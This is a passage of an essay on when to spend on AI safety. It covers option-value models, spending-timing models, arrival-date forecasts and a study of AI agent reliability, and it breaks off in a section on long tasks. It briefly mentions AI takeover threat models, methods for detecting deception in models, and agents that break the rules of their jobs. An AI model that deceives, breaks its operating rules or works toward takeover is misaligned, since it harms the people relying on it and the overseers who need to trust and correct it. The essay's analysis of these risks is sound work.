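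Wider uncertainty also favors waiting in this model. If the pollutant might prove harmless or twice as bad as expected, waiting is better by $0.51 billion, because society would regret spending the $2 billion even more in the harmless case. A skeptic could apply that to AI, where opinions vary enormously. Sims adds in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that in environmental models the sunk costs of policy often outweigh irreversible damage. These results are hard to carry over to AI because Pindyck's policy stops all later emissions whenever society adopts it, while safety work that starts late may not work at all.

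It also matters how people learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting, where time reveals a technology's effects, from learning by doing, where people find out by scaling it up. Much of what anyone knows about large AI models comes from building them. A skeptic who waits for evidence is therefore relying on AI companies to produce it, and the decisive evidence could come from the dangerous system itself. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, nobody can scale a technology back down, so restraint now preserves the option to stop later. They find that a regulator who doesn't know what a company knows gets the best worst-case result by setting a speed limit and adjusting it as information arrives. Option value here is a reason to delay the technology, but not to delay the safety work.

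### A two-period example

Suppose preparing for dangerous AI costs 10 and averts a loss of 500 if such AI arrives, which has probability $p$. A government can prepare now. Or it can wait and pay the 10 only if the AI arrives, with a chance $q$ of being ready in time. Preparing now costs 10 for certain, and the expected cost of waiting is

$$p\left[10 + 500(1-q)\right]$$

Preparing now is therefore cheaper when

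$$10 < p\left[10 + 500(1-q)\right] \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q < 1 - \frac{1-p}{50p}$$

At $p$ = 5%, the first inequality becomes $10 < 0.5 + 25(1-q)$, so preparing now is better if $q$ is below 0.62. At $p$ = 1%, the right-hand side is at most 5.1, so waiting is better for any $q$.

| Chance that dangerous AI arrives | Preparing now wins if the chance of being ready later is below |
|---|---|
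| 1% | never |
| 2% | 0.02 |
| 3% | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.92 |

If $p$ is 1%, waiting is better than preparing now because the expected loss is only 5. Spending 10 would be a mistake even if this were the last chance to prepare. Option value makes a difference only above 2%, where preparing now is better than never preparing, but waiting may be better still. If $p$ is 5% and $q$ is 0.9, preparing now costs 10, while never preparing has an expected loss of 25. Waiting has an expected cost of only 3, so the chance to wait is worth another 7.

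A late effort would probably be more expensive, but the extra cost matters much less than whether the effort would succeed. If preparing in a hurry costs 30, the break-even $q$ at 5% moves only from 0.62 to 0.66.

A distant median date is a poor guide to $q$, the chance of being ready given that the danger has arrived. A skeptic about dates may, like Erdil, still allow for a software-only singularity within a few years. If danger comes early, it may well come that way, leaving little time to respond. Such a skeptic should therefore not estimate $q$ by imagining the slow arrival they think most likely.

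The example also leaves out small steps. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, a company can commit, wait, or run a pilot. A pilot costs little and builds knowledge the company will need if it deploys AI later. A company that waits stays flexible but learns nothing about using AI in its own operations.

Suppose a government can likewise spend 1 now on testing laboratories and trained staff, raising $q$ from 0.4 to 0.8. At $p$ = 5%, the expected cost is 10 for full preparation, 15.5 for waiting and 6.5 for this small step. At $p$ = 1%, the figures are 10, 3.1 and 2.1. The small step has a lower expected cost than waiting whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a skeptic can be right to refuse full preparation and still have reason to pay for measures that make a later effort more likely to work.

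### The case for delay

In *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, the blogger Yarrow Bouchard (2026) makes the strongest case for waiting. Bouchard thinks dangerous AGI is highly unlikely within a decade but agrees that the risk deserves some money, "no more than low millions to start with", which should go to open inquiry. Researchers with academic credentials would ask which technologies could lead to AGI, whether anyone can predict its arrival, and whether it would be dangerous. They would publish in peer-reviewed journals and take none of the risk advocates' beliefs for granted. Funding would rise only if evidence of danger accumulated.

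Bouchard supports this with a thought experiment in which people in the 1890s somehow came to fear that city-destroying bombs would one day go off by accident. They could have done almost nothing about it because they knew so little of the physics. Bouchard suggests that by the late 1930s and the 1940s, people's ability to prevent such accidents was millions of times greater. If nobody knows even in general terms how AGI will work, money spent on safety later might also do millions of times as much good, and "delay is rational".

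This argument is good if you accept its premise, but the premise is hard to accept in 2026. Nobody in the 1890s had a primitive bomb to experiment on, whereas researchers today can copy an AI model, run it thousands of times under different conditions, change its training and examine what happens inside it. The dispute about the ceiling is about whether this kind of system or another will lead to AGI, and even LeCun has a definite idea of what should replace language models.

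Some of today's work would be useless on a different kind of AI. For example, a technique for checking a language model's written reasoning would not help with a system that writes nothing. Secure data centers, and inspectors with the power to demand test results, depend less on the AI's design. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) guessed that 1% to 30% of research on then-current language models would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. At the bottom of that range, early research would lose 99% of its value. That would be a strong reason to postpone much of it, but a hundredfold loss is ten thousand times smaller than a millionfold one.

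The history of the atomic bomb also shows how little time can pass between a discovery and the danger it creates. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. People who waited for that discovery before preparing for the bomb would have had less than seven years. Because academic peer review is slow, it is poorly suited to Bouchard's plan, which depends on noticing such an advance and raising the budget quickly.

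The "low millions" that Bouchard proposes for AGI is also too little for the work it is meant to fund. Bouchard cites a NASA telescope for finding asteroids, volcano monitoring and disease surveillance as precedents for studying a danger first. The $3 billion that Chevalier counted for planetary defense is something like a thousand times Bouchard's proposed budget. That budget would also cut worldwide safety spending, which was roughly $100 million in 2024, by more than 90%. Bouchard is right that research should test the risk advocates' assumptions instead of building on them. Testing them properly requires access to the best models and a staff who understand them, and such people can earn a great deal elsewhere.

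### Which work should come first

Toby Ord reached a less drastic version of Bouchard's conclusion twelve years earlier. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), he asked when an hour of work does the most good.

Ord started with "nearsightedness", the difficulty of seeing distant threats clearly, which favors working later. Someone might spend ten years on making self-improving AI safe, then learn that AI was not the main danger, that a different part of the problem was critical, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. They could have achieved more by starting when the threat was closer and clearer. Ord concluded that, other things being equal, an hour of work is worth more the later it comes.

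But four considerations favor working early. Course setting means working out whether people are pursuing the right goal and redirecting them if they are not, which prevents more wasted effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers education, political influence and better-run organizations, all of which are useful for longer if acquired early. Growth means using work now to obtain more work later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labor after two or three decades, and Ord thought an hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of later work. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast can lose its values or collapse. Serial depth is the number of steps that must be done in order. Research may need many such steps, and more money cannot make them simultaneous, just as builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before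 the ninth. Ord was least sure about this consideration because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

Ord then roughly estimated the size of these effects. Specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while early work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much as later work. He advised spending the next decade mainly on course setting, skills and growth, and leaving most research on particular risks until afterwards, except for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or win academic attention. Bouchard's open inquiry is course setting in Ord's sense, so Ord's reasoning supports doing it early and well.

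Ord's advice depended on how much time remained before advanced AI. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. His decade of preparation ended in 2024. A skeptic who still expects AI around 2040 has much less time left and knows far more about AI systems than anyone did in 2014, so nearsightedness is now a much weaker reason to postpone research. It remains a reason for someone who expects AGI after 2060, or from a technology not yet invented.

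### A model of when to spend

Ord hoped that someone would build quantitative models of these effects, and Cook and Corlouer did so in October 2022. In their model a single funder controls all the money committed to AI risk. Each year the funder chooses how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over the people building AI, and how much to invest for later. With their standard values, money and research change as follows:

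$$\dot M = rM - x_R - x_I, \qquad \dot R = x_R^{0.3} - 0.03R$$

$M$ is the money and $r$ the return on it, $x_R$ and $x_I$ are yearly spending on research and influence, and $R$ is the stock of research, which loses 3% of its value a year. Influence follows a similar equation but fades faster, with a half-life of under three years. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well, $Q$, is an S-shaped function of preparedness: extra work achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again. The funder maximizes

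$$U = \int_0^\infty Q(t)\,p(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt$$

where $p(t)$ describes how likely AGI is to arrive at each date and $d$ is a 2% annual discount, mainly for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

Cook and Corlouer started the funder with $4 billion, growing at 20% a year and eventually at 8.5%. They varied the median date of AGI and the difficulty of making it safe. In the easy, medium and hard cases, the chance of success if AGI arrived at once was 25%, 10% and 4%. The best average spending for 2022–2030, as a share of the money available each year, came out roughly as follows:

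| Difficulty | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Funders at the time were spending at most 3%. The best spending rate is lower for later dates, but even the lowest rate in the table is higher than what funders were spending. Cook then drew nearly all the inputs at random to find a policy that worked well under many assumptions. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards.

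Saving nearly everything until AGI is close is not the best policy in the model, in large part because of the exponent of 0.3. A funder who multiplies one year's research budget by a hundred gets only about four times as much new research, because good projects and good people run out. Cook and Corlouer also tried adding a "fire alarm" that gives the funder six months' warning of AGI. They assumed that last-minute money would achieve even less, with an exponent of 0.05, so that a hundredfold budget buys only about a quarter more research. The alarm still improved the expected result by 36%, and it raised the best rate of spending beforehand. Waiting was not the best policy even with the alarm, which is the most favorable situation for it because all doubt about dates is removed.

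These results depend on guesses for around forty inputs. Cook reported spending "at least five minutes" thinking about each one, and sometimes no more. The $4 billion was an estimate of AI's share of a $32.3 billion total. That total included the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after publication. Halving the starting money in the model lowers the discounted chance of success from about 0.32 to 0.22. It may also change the advice, because a funder with a tenth of the money does better to save until it has enough to reach the steep part of the S-curve.

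A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought 2% was far too high for the risk of other catastrophes. A lower rate would favor waiting. Another objection was that, in a second version of the model, the most intense effort begins after the single most likely date for AGI. The commenter asked whether such an odd result was a reason to reject the model.

Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out research by outsiders. If universities and companies would solve the problem anyway, the funder's schedule hardly matters. That is most plausible if AGI is distant, so the model is least reliable for people who doubt that AGI is near. The model also takes the safety budget as given, so it can give these people a reason to spend an existing fund more slowly, but it can't show whether the fund should be smaller.

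In a newer paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models how much better safety research would have to become for waiting to be worthwhile. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and covers the eighteen months an AI company would need, at full speed, to build AI that surpasses top experts in nearly everything. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe without a pause, a figure from the AI Futures Project. The company can pause development for twelve months at any point and move its research computing power to safety. Safety research may be more productive later because stronger models can help with it, and early findings may stop applying as models change.

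| Productivity of safety research at the end, relative to the start | Share of early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to pause | Fall in risk from pausing at once (points) | Fall in risk from pausing in the best month (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Triple | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Triple | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

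Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, an immediate pause gets most of the benefit, because a delayed pause leaves the earlier months unprotected. Gan warns that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk. The scenario also starts with AI that a skeptic may think will never exist, so it is evidence about timing for people who accept that such AI is coming. Bouchard could reply that tripled productivity is a much smaller change than the one from the 1890s to the 1940s, and with changes that large the answer could well be different.

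The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models the choice from the point of view of people now alive, who will die of other causes if AI does not help them. For many settings of his model, it is also best to pause late, reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He adds that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

### Building capacity while holding back on rules

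In the essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should build the ability to regulate AI now but hold off on most of the regulation. They assume that transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, has a real chance of arriving within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to handle it. They also assume that governments will have to oversee it to some degree because it will have military uses, and that the necessary institutions take years to build.

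In the two-period example, the last assumption means that $q$ is low for any government that has done nothing. Agencies need time to recruit scarce experts, arrange secure ways to share information and obtain flexible legal powers. Winter and Bullock argue that if agencies begin only when the danger is unmistakable, the best time to act will probably have passed.

Rules are different because governments are bad at predicting technology and find it hard to change their own laws. Winter and Bullock's example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another one to change the threshold.

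They apply the same reasoning to laws against regulation. Someone who takes option value seriously should be as wary of a hard-to-reverse ban on AI rules as of hard-to-reverse rules. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that, in its original form, would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it probably would not have reversed the ban if the ban had proved a mistake.

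Winter and Bullock mostly want to give governments better information and more experts. AI companies would report test results and security measures to the government, and independent auditors would check them. Employees could report serious dangers without losing their jobs, even if no company had broken a law. Governments would fund their own testing institutes, set security standards to keep foreign spies from stealing models, pay enough to attract experts, and keep a reserve of private specialists to call on in an emergency. Some rules could take effect only when a model reached a specified level of capability. The burden on companies would be small. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

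Officials who acquire the means to regulate may use them too soon. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They also leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals, because a government could use them against its opponents. The danger remains, but testing staff and whistleblower protections are much harder to abuse than the power to seize a company.

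Their view of the budget is less convincing, because returns diminish. They would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money and effort, arguing that a 5% chance of helping with such an important transition would justify the cost of any realistic measure. But in the two-period example with $p$ at 5%, raising the chance of being ready from 0.4 to 0.8 is worth 10, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 is worth 2.5, and from 0.9 to 0.95 only 1.25. At some point, another million would do more good if it were spent on preparing for a pandemic.

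Winter and Bullock do not try to prove that transformative AI may be near, and they concede that if progress levels off and such systems are clearly not coming, their policies "would mostly be redundant". A skeptic who is certain that progress will level off therefore has little reason to adopt them. A skeptic who allows a 5% chance that dangerous AI will arrive should still take the small step in the example, even though it has a 95% chance of being unnecessary, because it costs 1 and lowers the expected loss by 10.

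## Models of dividing effort between early and late arrival dates

A team that decides to start safety work now still has to choose which arrival date to prepare for. It can write an emergency plan for AI that arrives next year, or train students who will be useful in the late 2030s. People who doubt early arrival and people who expect it may therefore want to spend similar amounts on quite different things.

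### A range of dates

Few forecasters have a single date in mind. In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI, by which he meant AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that was doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance of arrival before 2029 and a 10% chance of no arrival before the 2120s.

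Kokotajlo is known for predicting early dates, but his range was also wide. In the forecast that Ord reproduced, the most likely year for AI to match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive work was 2028, but the chance of this happening by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The chance of arrival was 28% in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later than that.

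Ord thinks everyone's forecast should have roughly this shape, because well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range has to believe most of the others are wrong, and many of the others are unsure. He also suspects that some of the disagreement is only apparent. If a risk advocate says AI could transform the world within a few years and a skeptic replies that ten or twenty years is more likely, both are right on Ord's distribution.

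The early forecasts have since become much earlier. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR reported on the speed of progress at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that below 4%. Unless somebody deliberately slows development, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

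Others changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Erdil's forecast stayed at 2040. Ord told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that his median was still 2038, though he could not rule out arrival within nine months. They recorded that interview in July, before the METR report.

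Some evidence suggests that late forecasts deserve less weight than they used to. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. This gives skeptics good reason to shift some probability toward earlier dates. It doesn't settle when transformative AI will arrive, because someone can underestimate 18 months of progress and still be right that the last steps will take decades. Even at the top of Lifland and colleagues' range, there is a 35% chance that full automation of white-collar work will take until 2028 or later.

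### Convenient dates and waiting for certainty

A minister who hears that experts' predicted arrival dates for advanced AI range from next year to the next century may feel free to plan for whichever date is convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider no eruption credible.

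Ord also told Wiblin that a year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if the town plans only for evacuation and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, the town will have wasted time it could have spent building the earthworks. The example therefore counts equally against people who prepare only for 2027.

Ord also warns against waiting until the experts agree. He thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be possible. The November forecasts show how little time there might be. Strong evidence changed the minds of people who follow the subject full-time, but it arrived about a year before the event they now predict. The evidence didn't produce agreement either, since Erdil and Kokotajlo were still debating the matter two weeks later.

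Ord believes that governments, universities and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival. But he worries that people who already work on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging against early dates and started betting on them.

### Probability times leverage

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor proposed setting the priority of preparing for each arrival date by multiplying the date's probability by its leverage, which is how much good a given effort would do if AI arrived then. An unlikely date can deserve more effort than a likely one if preparing for it would do enough more good.

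To estimate leverage, let $S$ be the chance that humanity avoids a takeover by AI, and let $V$ be the value of the future if it does. In the version they posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, MacAskill and Taylor measure $V$ on a scale where 0 is the future after a takeover and 1 is the best future people could achieve. If some piece of work raises $S$ by $\Delta S$ and $V$ by $\Delta V$, the total gain is

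$$\underbrace{\Delta S \times V}_{\text{takeover impact}} \;+\; \underbrace{(S+\Delta S)\times \Delta V}_{\text{trajectory impact}}$$

Takeover impact comes from making a takeover less likely. Its size depends on $V$, because preventing a takeover achieves more if the future it saves is good. Trajectory impact comes from improving that future, for example by making it harder for a small group to use AI to seize power. Its size depends on $S$, because the improvements have no value if AI takes over anyway.

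MacAskill and Taylor then compared three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Each estimated $V$, assuming no takeover, by multiplying the chances of avoiding four bad outcomes. Each chance in the table also assumes the world has avoided the outcomes above it.

| Chance of avoiding (%) | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
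|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling almost everything | 76 | 80 | 75 | 80.1 | 86.5 | 80.1 |
| Another catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic | 97 | 96 | 95 | 98.5 | 97 | 95.5 |
| Too few people in power with good enough values | 57 | 65 | 55 | 16 | 19.5 | 13.7 |
| Failure to think values through or trade fairly | 50 | 55 | 40 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 40.1 |
| **Value of the future ($V$)** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

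The future comes out 29% more valuable in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's numbers and 54% more on MacAskill's, which they round to 30–50%. If AI arrives early, they expect it to improve so suddenly that a few people could use it to take control. If it arrives late, they think China is more likely to be in the lead, and that extreme concentration of power is more likely there than in the United States. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16. With that correction, the advantage of 2035 over 2045 falls from 93% to about 75%.)

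If AI is equally likely to arrive in 2027 or 2035, a researcher who could lower the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could lower it by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could do this. The risk is probably higher if AI comes early, so there is more of it to remove, and fewer other people will have had time to work on it.

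MacAskill and Taylor advise funders, however, to focus on arrival dates closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years, when there are too few trained people to hire. By 2035 the money could have grown, new organizations would exist to receive it, and some of it might pay for any number of AI workers as good as human researchers. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively suggest that people who want to improve the long-term future focus on dates like 2045, because they expect the chance of avoiding an AI takeover to rise as society gets more time to prepare.

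They call this a "rough research note" and several of its inputs "illegible guesses". Before doing the calculation, they thought later arrival would probably mean a better future. Afterwards, they wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They want readers to take away the importance of $V$ more than any particular estimate of it.

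The numbers also depend on moral and political views that many skeptics would reject. Someone who supports safety work only because it protects people now alive, as in Jones's model, has little reason to think those lives worth 30–50% more in 2035. For that person, $V$ is roughly the same at every date, so a researcher should aim at 2027 if their work would reduce the risk even slightly more for that date than for a later one.

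The choice also depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is, and skeptics about the danger may have more reason than pessimists to prepare for early arrival. Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that people who consider a catastrophe unlikely will probably expect one mainly if AI arrives unusually fast. The typical catastrophe might then come at the 20th percentile of their forecast for AI's arrival, well before the median. Pessimists who think early arrival almost certainly ends in disaster may instead do more good by preparing for late arrival, when disaster could still be prevented.

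Delaney leans toward planning for about the 30th percentile. For Ord, whose 20th percentile was 2031 and whose median is 2038, that would be the early or middle 2030s. Delaney admits that picking one percentile is very simplistic and that in theory people should weigh their impact across all possible arrival dates.

### A worked example

Suppose there are three possible arrival dates, 2028, 2036 and 2046. An early forecaster and a late forecaster disagree about the probabilities but agree about leverage. The leverage of researchers is highest for 2028 and that of money is highest for 2036, much as MacAskill and Taylor suggest. Returns diminish, so if $n$ researchers are already preparing for a date with probability $p$ and leverage $L$, the benefit of adding another is

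$$\frac{p \times L}{n}$$

Each forecaster keeps hiring for a date until this benefit falls to 0.01, which happens when $n$ reaches $100 \times p \times L$. They apply the same rule to money, measured in millions of dollars. All the numbers are invented.

| | 2028 | 2036 | 2046 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster's probability | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Late forecaster's probability | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
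| Leverage of researchers | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Early forecaster's researchers | 180 | 60 | 10 | 250 |
| Late forecaster's researchers | 30 | 60 | 60 | 150 |
| Leverage of money | 1 | 3 | 1 | |
| Early forecaster's spending ($ million) | 60 | 90 | 10 | 160 |
| Late forecaster's spending ($ million) | 10 | 90 | 60 | 160 |

The late forecaster spends the same amount of money as the early forecaster but divides it differently, hiring one-sixth as many researchers for 2028, six times as many for 2046, and 40% fewer in total. The late forecaster still assigns 20% of their researchers to 2028, an arrival date they consider only 10% likely, because work for that date has the highest leverage.

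The totals depend on the leverage figures. If researchers' leverage for 2028 were 5 instead of 3, the early forecaster would want 370 researchers and the late forecaster 170, less than half as many. The late forecaster's doubts only move probability from one date to another, while a skeptic about the ceiling takes probability away from all the dates. If the late forecaster lowered the probability of 2046 to 20% and put the other 40% on "never", they would want 110 researchers and $120 million.

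Ord and Delaney both recommend that people specialize, so that somebody is preparing for each plausible date and nobody has to divide their own career in these proportions. Delaney thinks staff at leading AI companies should concentrate on very early arrival and high-school students on later arrival, even if they all have the same forecast.

### Which work suits which date

If AI arrives within a year or two, the most useful work relies on techniques and people already available. MacAskill and Taylor give the example of a detailed plan for reducing risk with existing methods. Delaney adds internal policy at AI companies, where a new rule can take effect in weeks. US government policy matters for nearly every arrival date.

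Other work pays off only after years. Students have to graduate and find jobs before they can help, and politicians usually hold minor offices before important ones. MacAskill and Taylor also include the growth of AI safety research in China, because it will take a long time and because China's attitude will matter more if AI arrives late. Ord says a European or international alternative to an American AI project would be pointless if AI were two years away, but could be the most important project of all if AI were ten years away.

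Institutions and research fields grow slowly but can become very large. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago and not understanding what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of specialists, and governments compete for their advice.

The risk that such work comes too late can be estimated. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including writing, publishing delays and the time readers take to respond. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In general, if $f$ is the chance that AI arrives first and makes the project worthless, the project has to be $1/(1-f)$ times as good as the best quick alternative to match it. For Ord, that is 1.25 times. At the top of Lifland and colleagues' range, a 65% chance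 that AI will automate white-collar work before 2028, it is nearly 3 times. Including the chance of arrival between 2028 and the end of the five years would raise it further.

Three times is a demanding standard, but some projects meet it. Ord's charity, Giving What We Can, started in 2009 and now has more than 10,000 members, and he thinks they have done thousands of times as much good as he could have done alone. That success is exceptional, and founders can't know beforehand whether their own project will match it. Ord guesses, more cautiously, that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for the chance that AI arrives first.

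Unfinished work might also keep some of its value. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people could hand incomplete theories of alignment to AI researchers, which could develop them quickly. Without such theories, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgment about what to study. One commenter guessed that early arrival would still make long-term research ten times less useful, because it takes time away from work on systems that are about to exist. Others doubted that anyone could trust the AI, or that companies would give it enough computing power to do the research. The argument holds only if AI is good at research and honest about it, so people who doubt AI's reliability should give it little weight.

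### Does work for early dates stay useful?

If preparing for early arrival were just as valuable when AI arrived late, even people who doubt that AI will arrive early could prepare for early arrival. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt comes close to saying this in a reply to Ord. He gives the full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He expects work on early dates to "transfer pretty well" to later ones in most areas, and thinks work for late dates is less useful if AI comes early. Planning is also easier for a world that resembles the present one.

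Delaney agrees that switching from a plan for early arrival to one for late arrival is easier than the reverse. If AI arrives late, people who prepared for early arrival will have time to make a new plan, but if it arrives early, people who prepared for late arrival may have no time to do so. MacAskill and Taylor add that urgent research creates a community of researchers who can move on to other problems.

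However, some work to prepare for a late arrival can't wait until the early dates have passed. Delaney's example is community building. If a skeptic is right that AI will come in 2040, training that starts in 2027 will produce experts with a decade of experience by then, but starting in 2035 would leave too little time.

Ord also thinks that preparing for early dates can do damage. American controls on chip exports may slow China down for a few years, but by 2035 China will have had 13 years and a strong reason to build its own chip industry. He writes that officials considered this when they drafted the controls, but were thinking mainly about nearer dates. He also worries that companies will give up their principles to please the current administration, which may have been out of office for years by the time it matters. If people who warn about AI risk talk too much about 2027 and nothing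 happens, the public may stop listening to them.

Greenblatt and Ord may be thinking of different kinds of work. A method for detecting deception in today's models, or a team that knows how to run such tests, will probably still have at least some value in 2040 if AI systems then resemble today's. Ord's examples of damage are all political: a trade restriction, an alliance with whoever is in power, and a public prediction. Someone skeptical of early dates therefore has little reason to object to technical work for early arrival, but good reason to ask what any urgent policy will do if AI takes another fifteen years. Mowshowitz asks something similar of risk advocates. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.

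## Experiments on whether more capable systems are more reliable

How long unreliability remains a reason for AI safety work depends on what happens to errors as models become more capable. If the errors disappear, the need for testing and monitoring shrinks with every release, but if they only move to harder tasks, the need lasts as long as people keep giving AI harder tasks.

### Accuracy and reliability

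AI agents are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Most tests of them report average accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy leaves out most of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability. They measured four other properties. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with different wording, a failed tool or a changed data format. Predictability includes calibration, and a well-calibrated agent is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, covers how often an agent breaks the rules of its job and how severe the worst violation is.

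For consistency, they calculate

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat p_t - 1\right)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed. Suppose two agents each have an accuracy of 60%. One completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time and scores 1. The other completes every task in three attempts out of five and scores 0.04. A company could give the first agent those 60 tasks and leave the rest to people. With the second, nobody knows beforehand which attempts will fail.

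Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The agents attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

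Accuracy rose substantially over those 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules. But consistency remained low, and on GAIA the agents got no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request.

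The consistency result needs careful interpretation because the formula also gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails. If an old model never completes a task and a new one completes it 80% of the time, consistency falls from 1 to 0.36 even though the new model is better at the task. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, and they suggest that large models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. But small models may also score well partly because they fail the hard tasks every time.

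Their safety score has a different weakness. They leave it out of the overall average so that rare disasters stay visible, but the score is itself an average, the frequency of violations multiplied by their severity. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score as one that commits a severe violation in 1%, though an airline would probably prefer the first.

Rabanser and colleagues also address the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model with perfect accuracy would also be consistent and well calibrated, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. This is a significant concession, because it implies that enough capability does bring reliability on any given task. The remaining unreliability is on tasks near the limit of what models can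 do.

### Longer tasks

A low error rate can still ruin a long task, like the hundred-step takeover plan discussed earlier. If an agent gets each step right with probability $s$, and any mistake is fatal, it completes $n$ steps with probability $s^n$:

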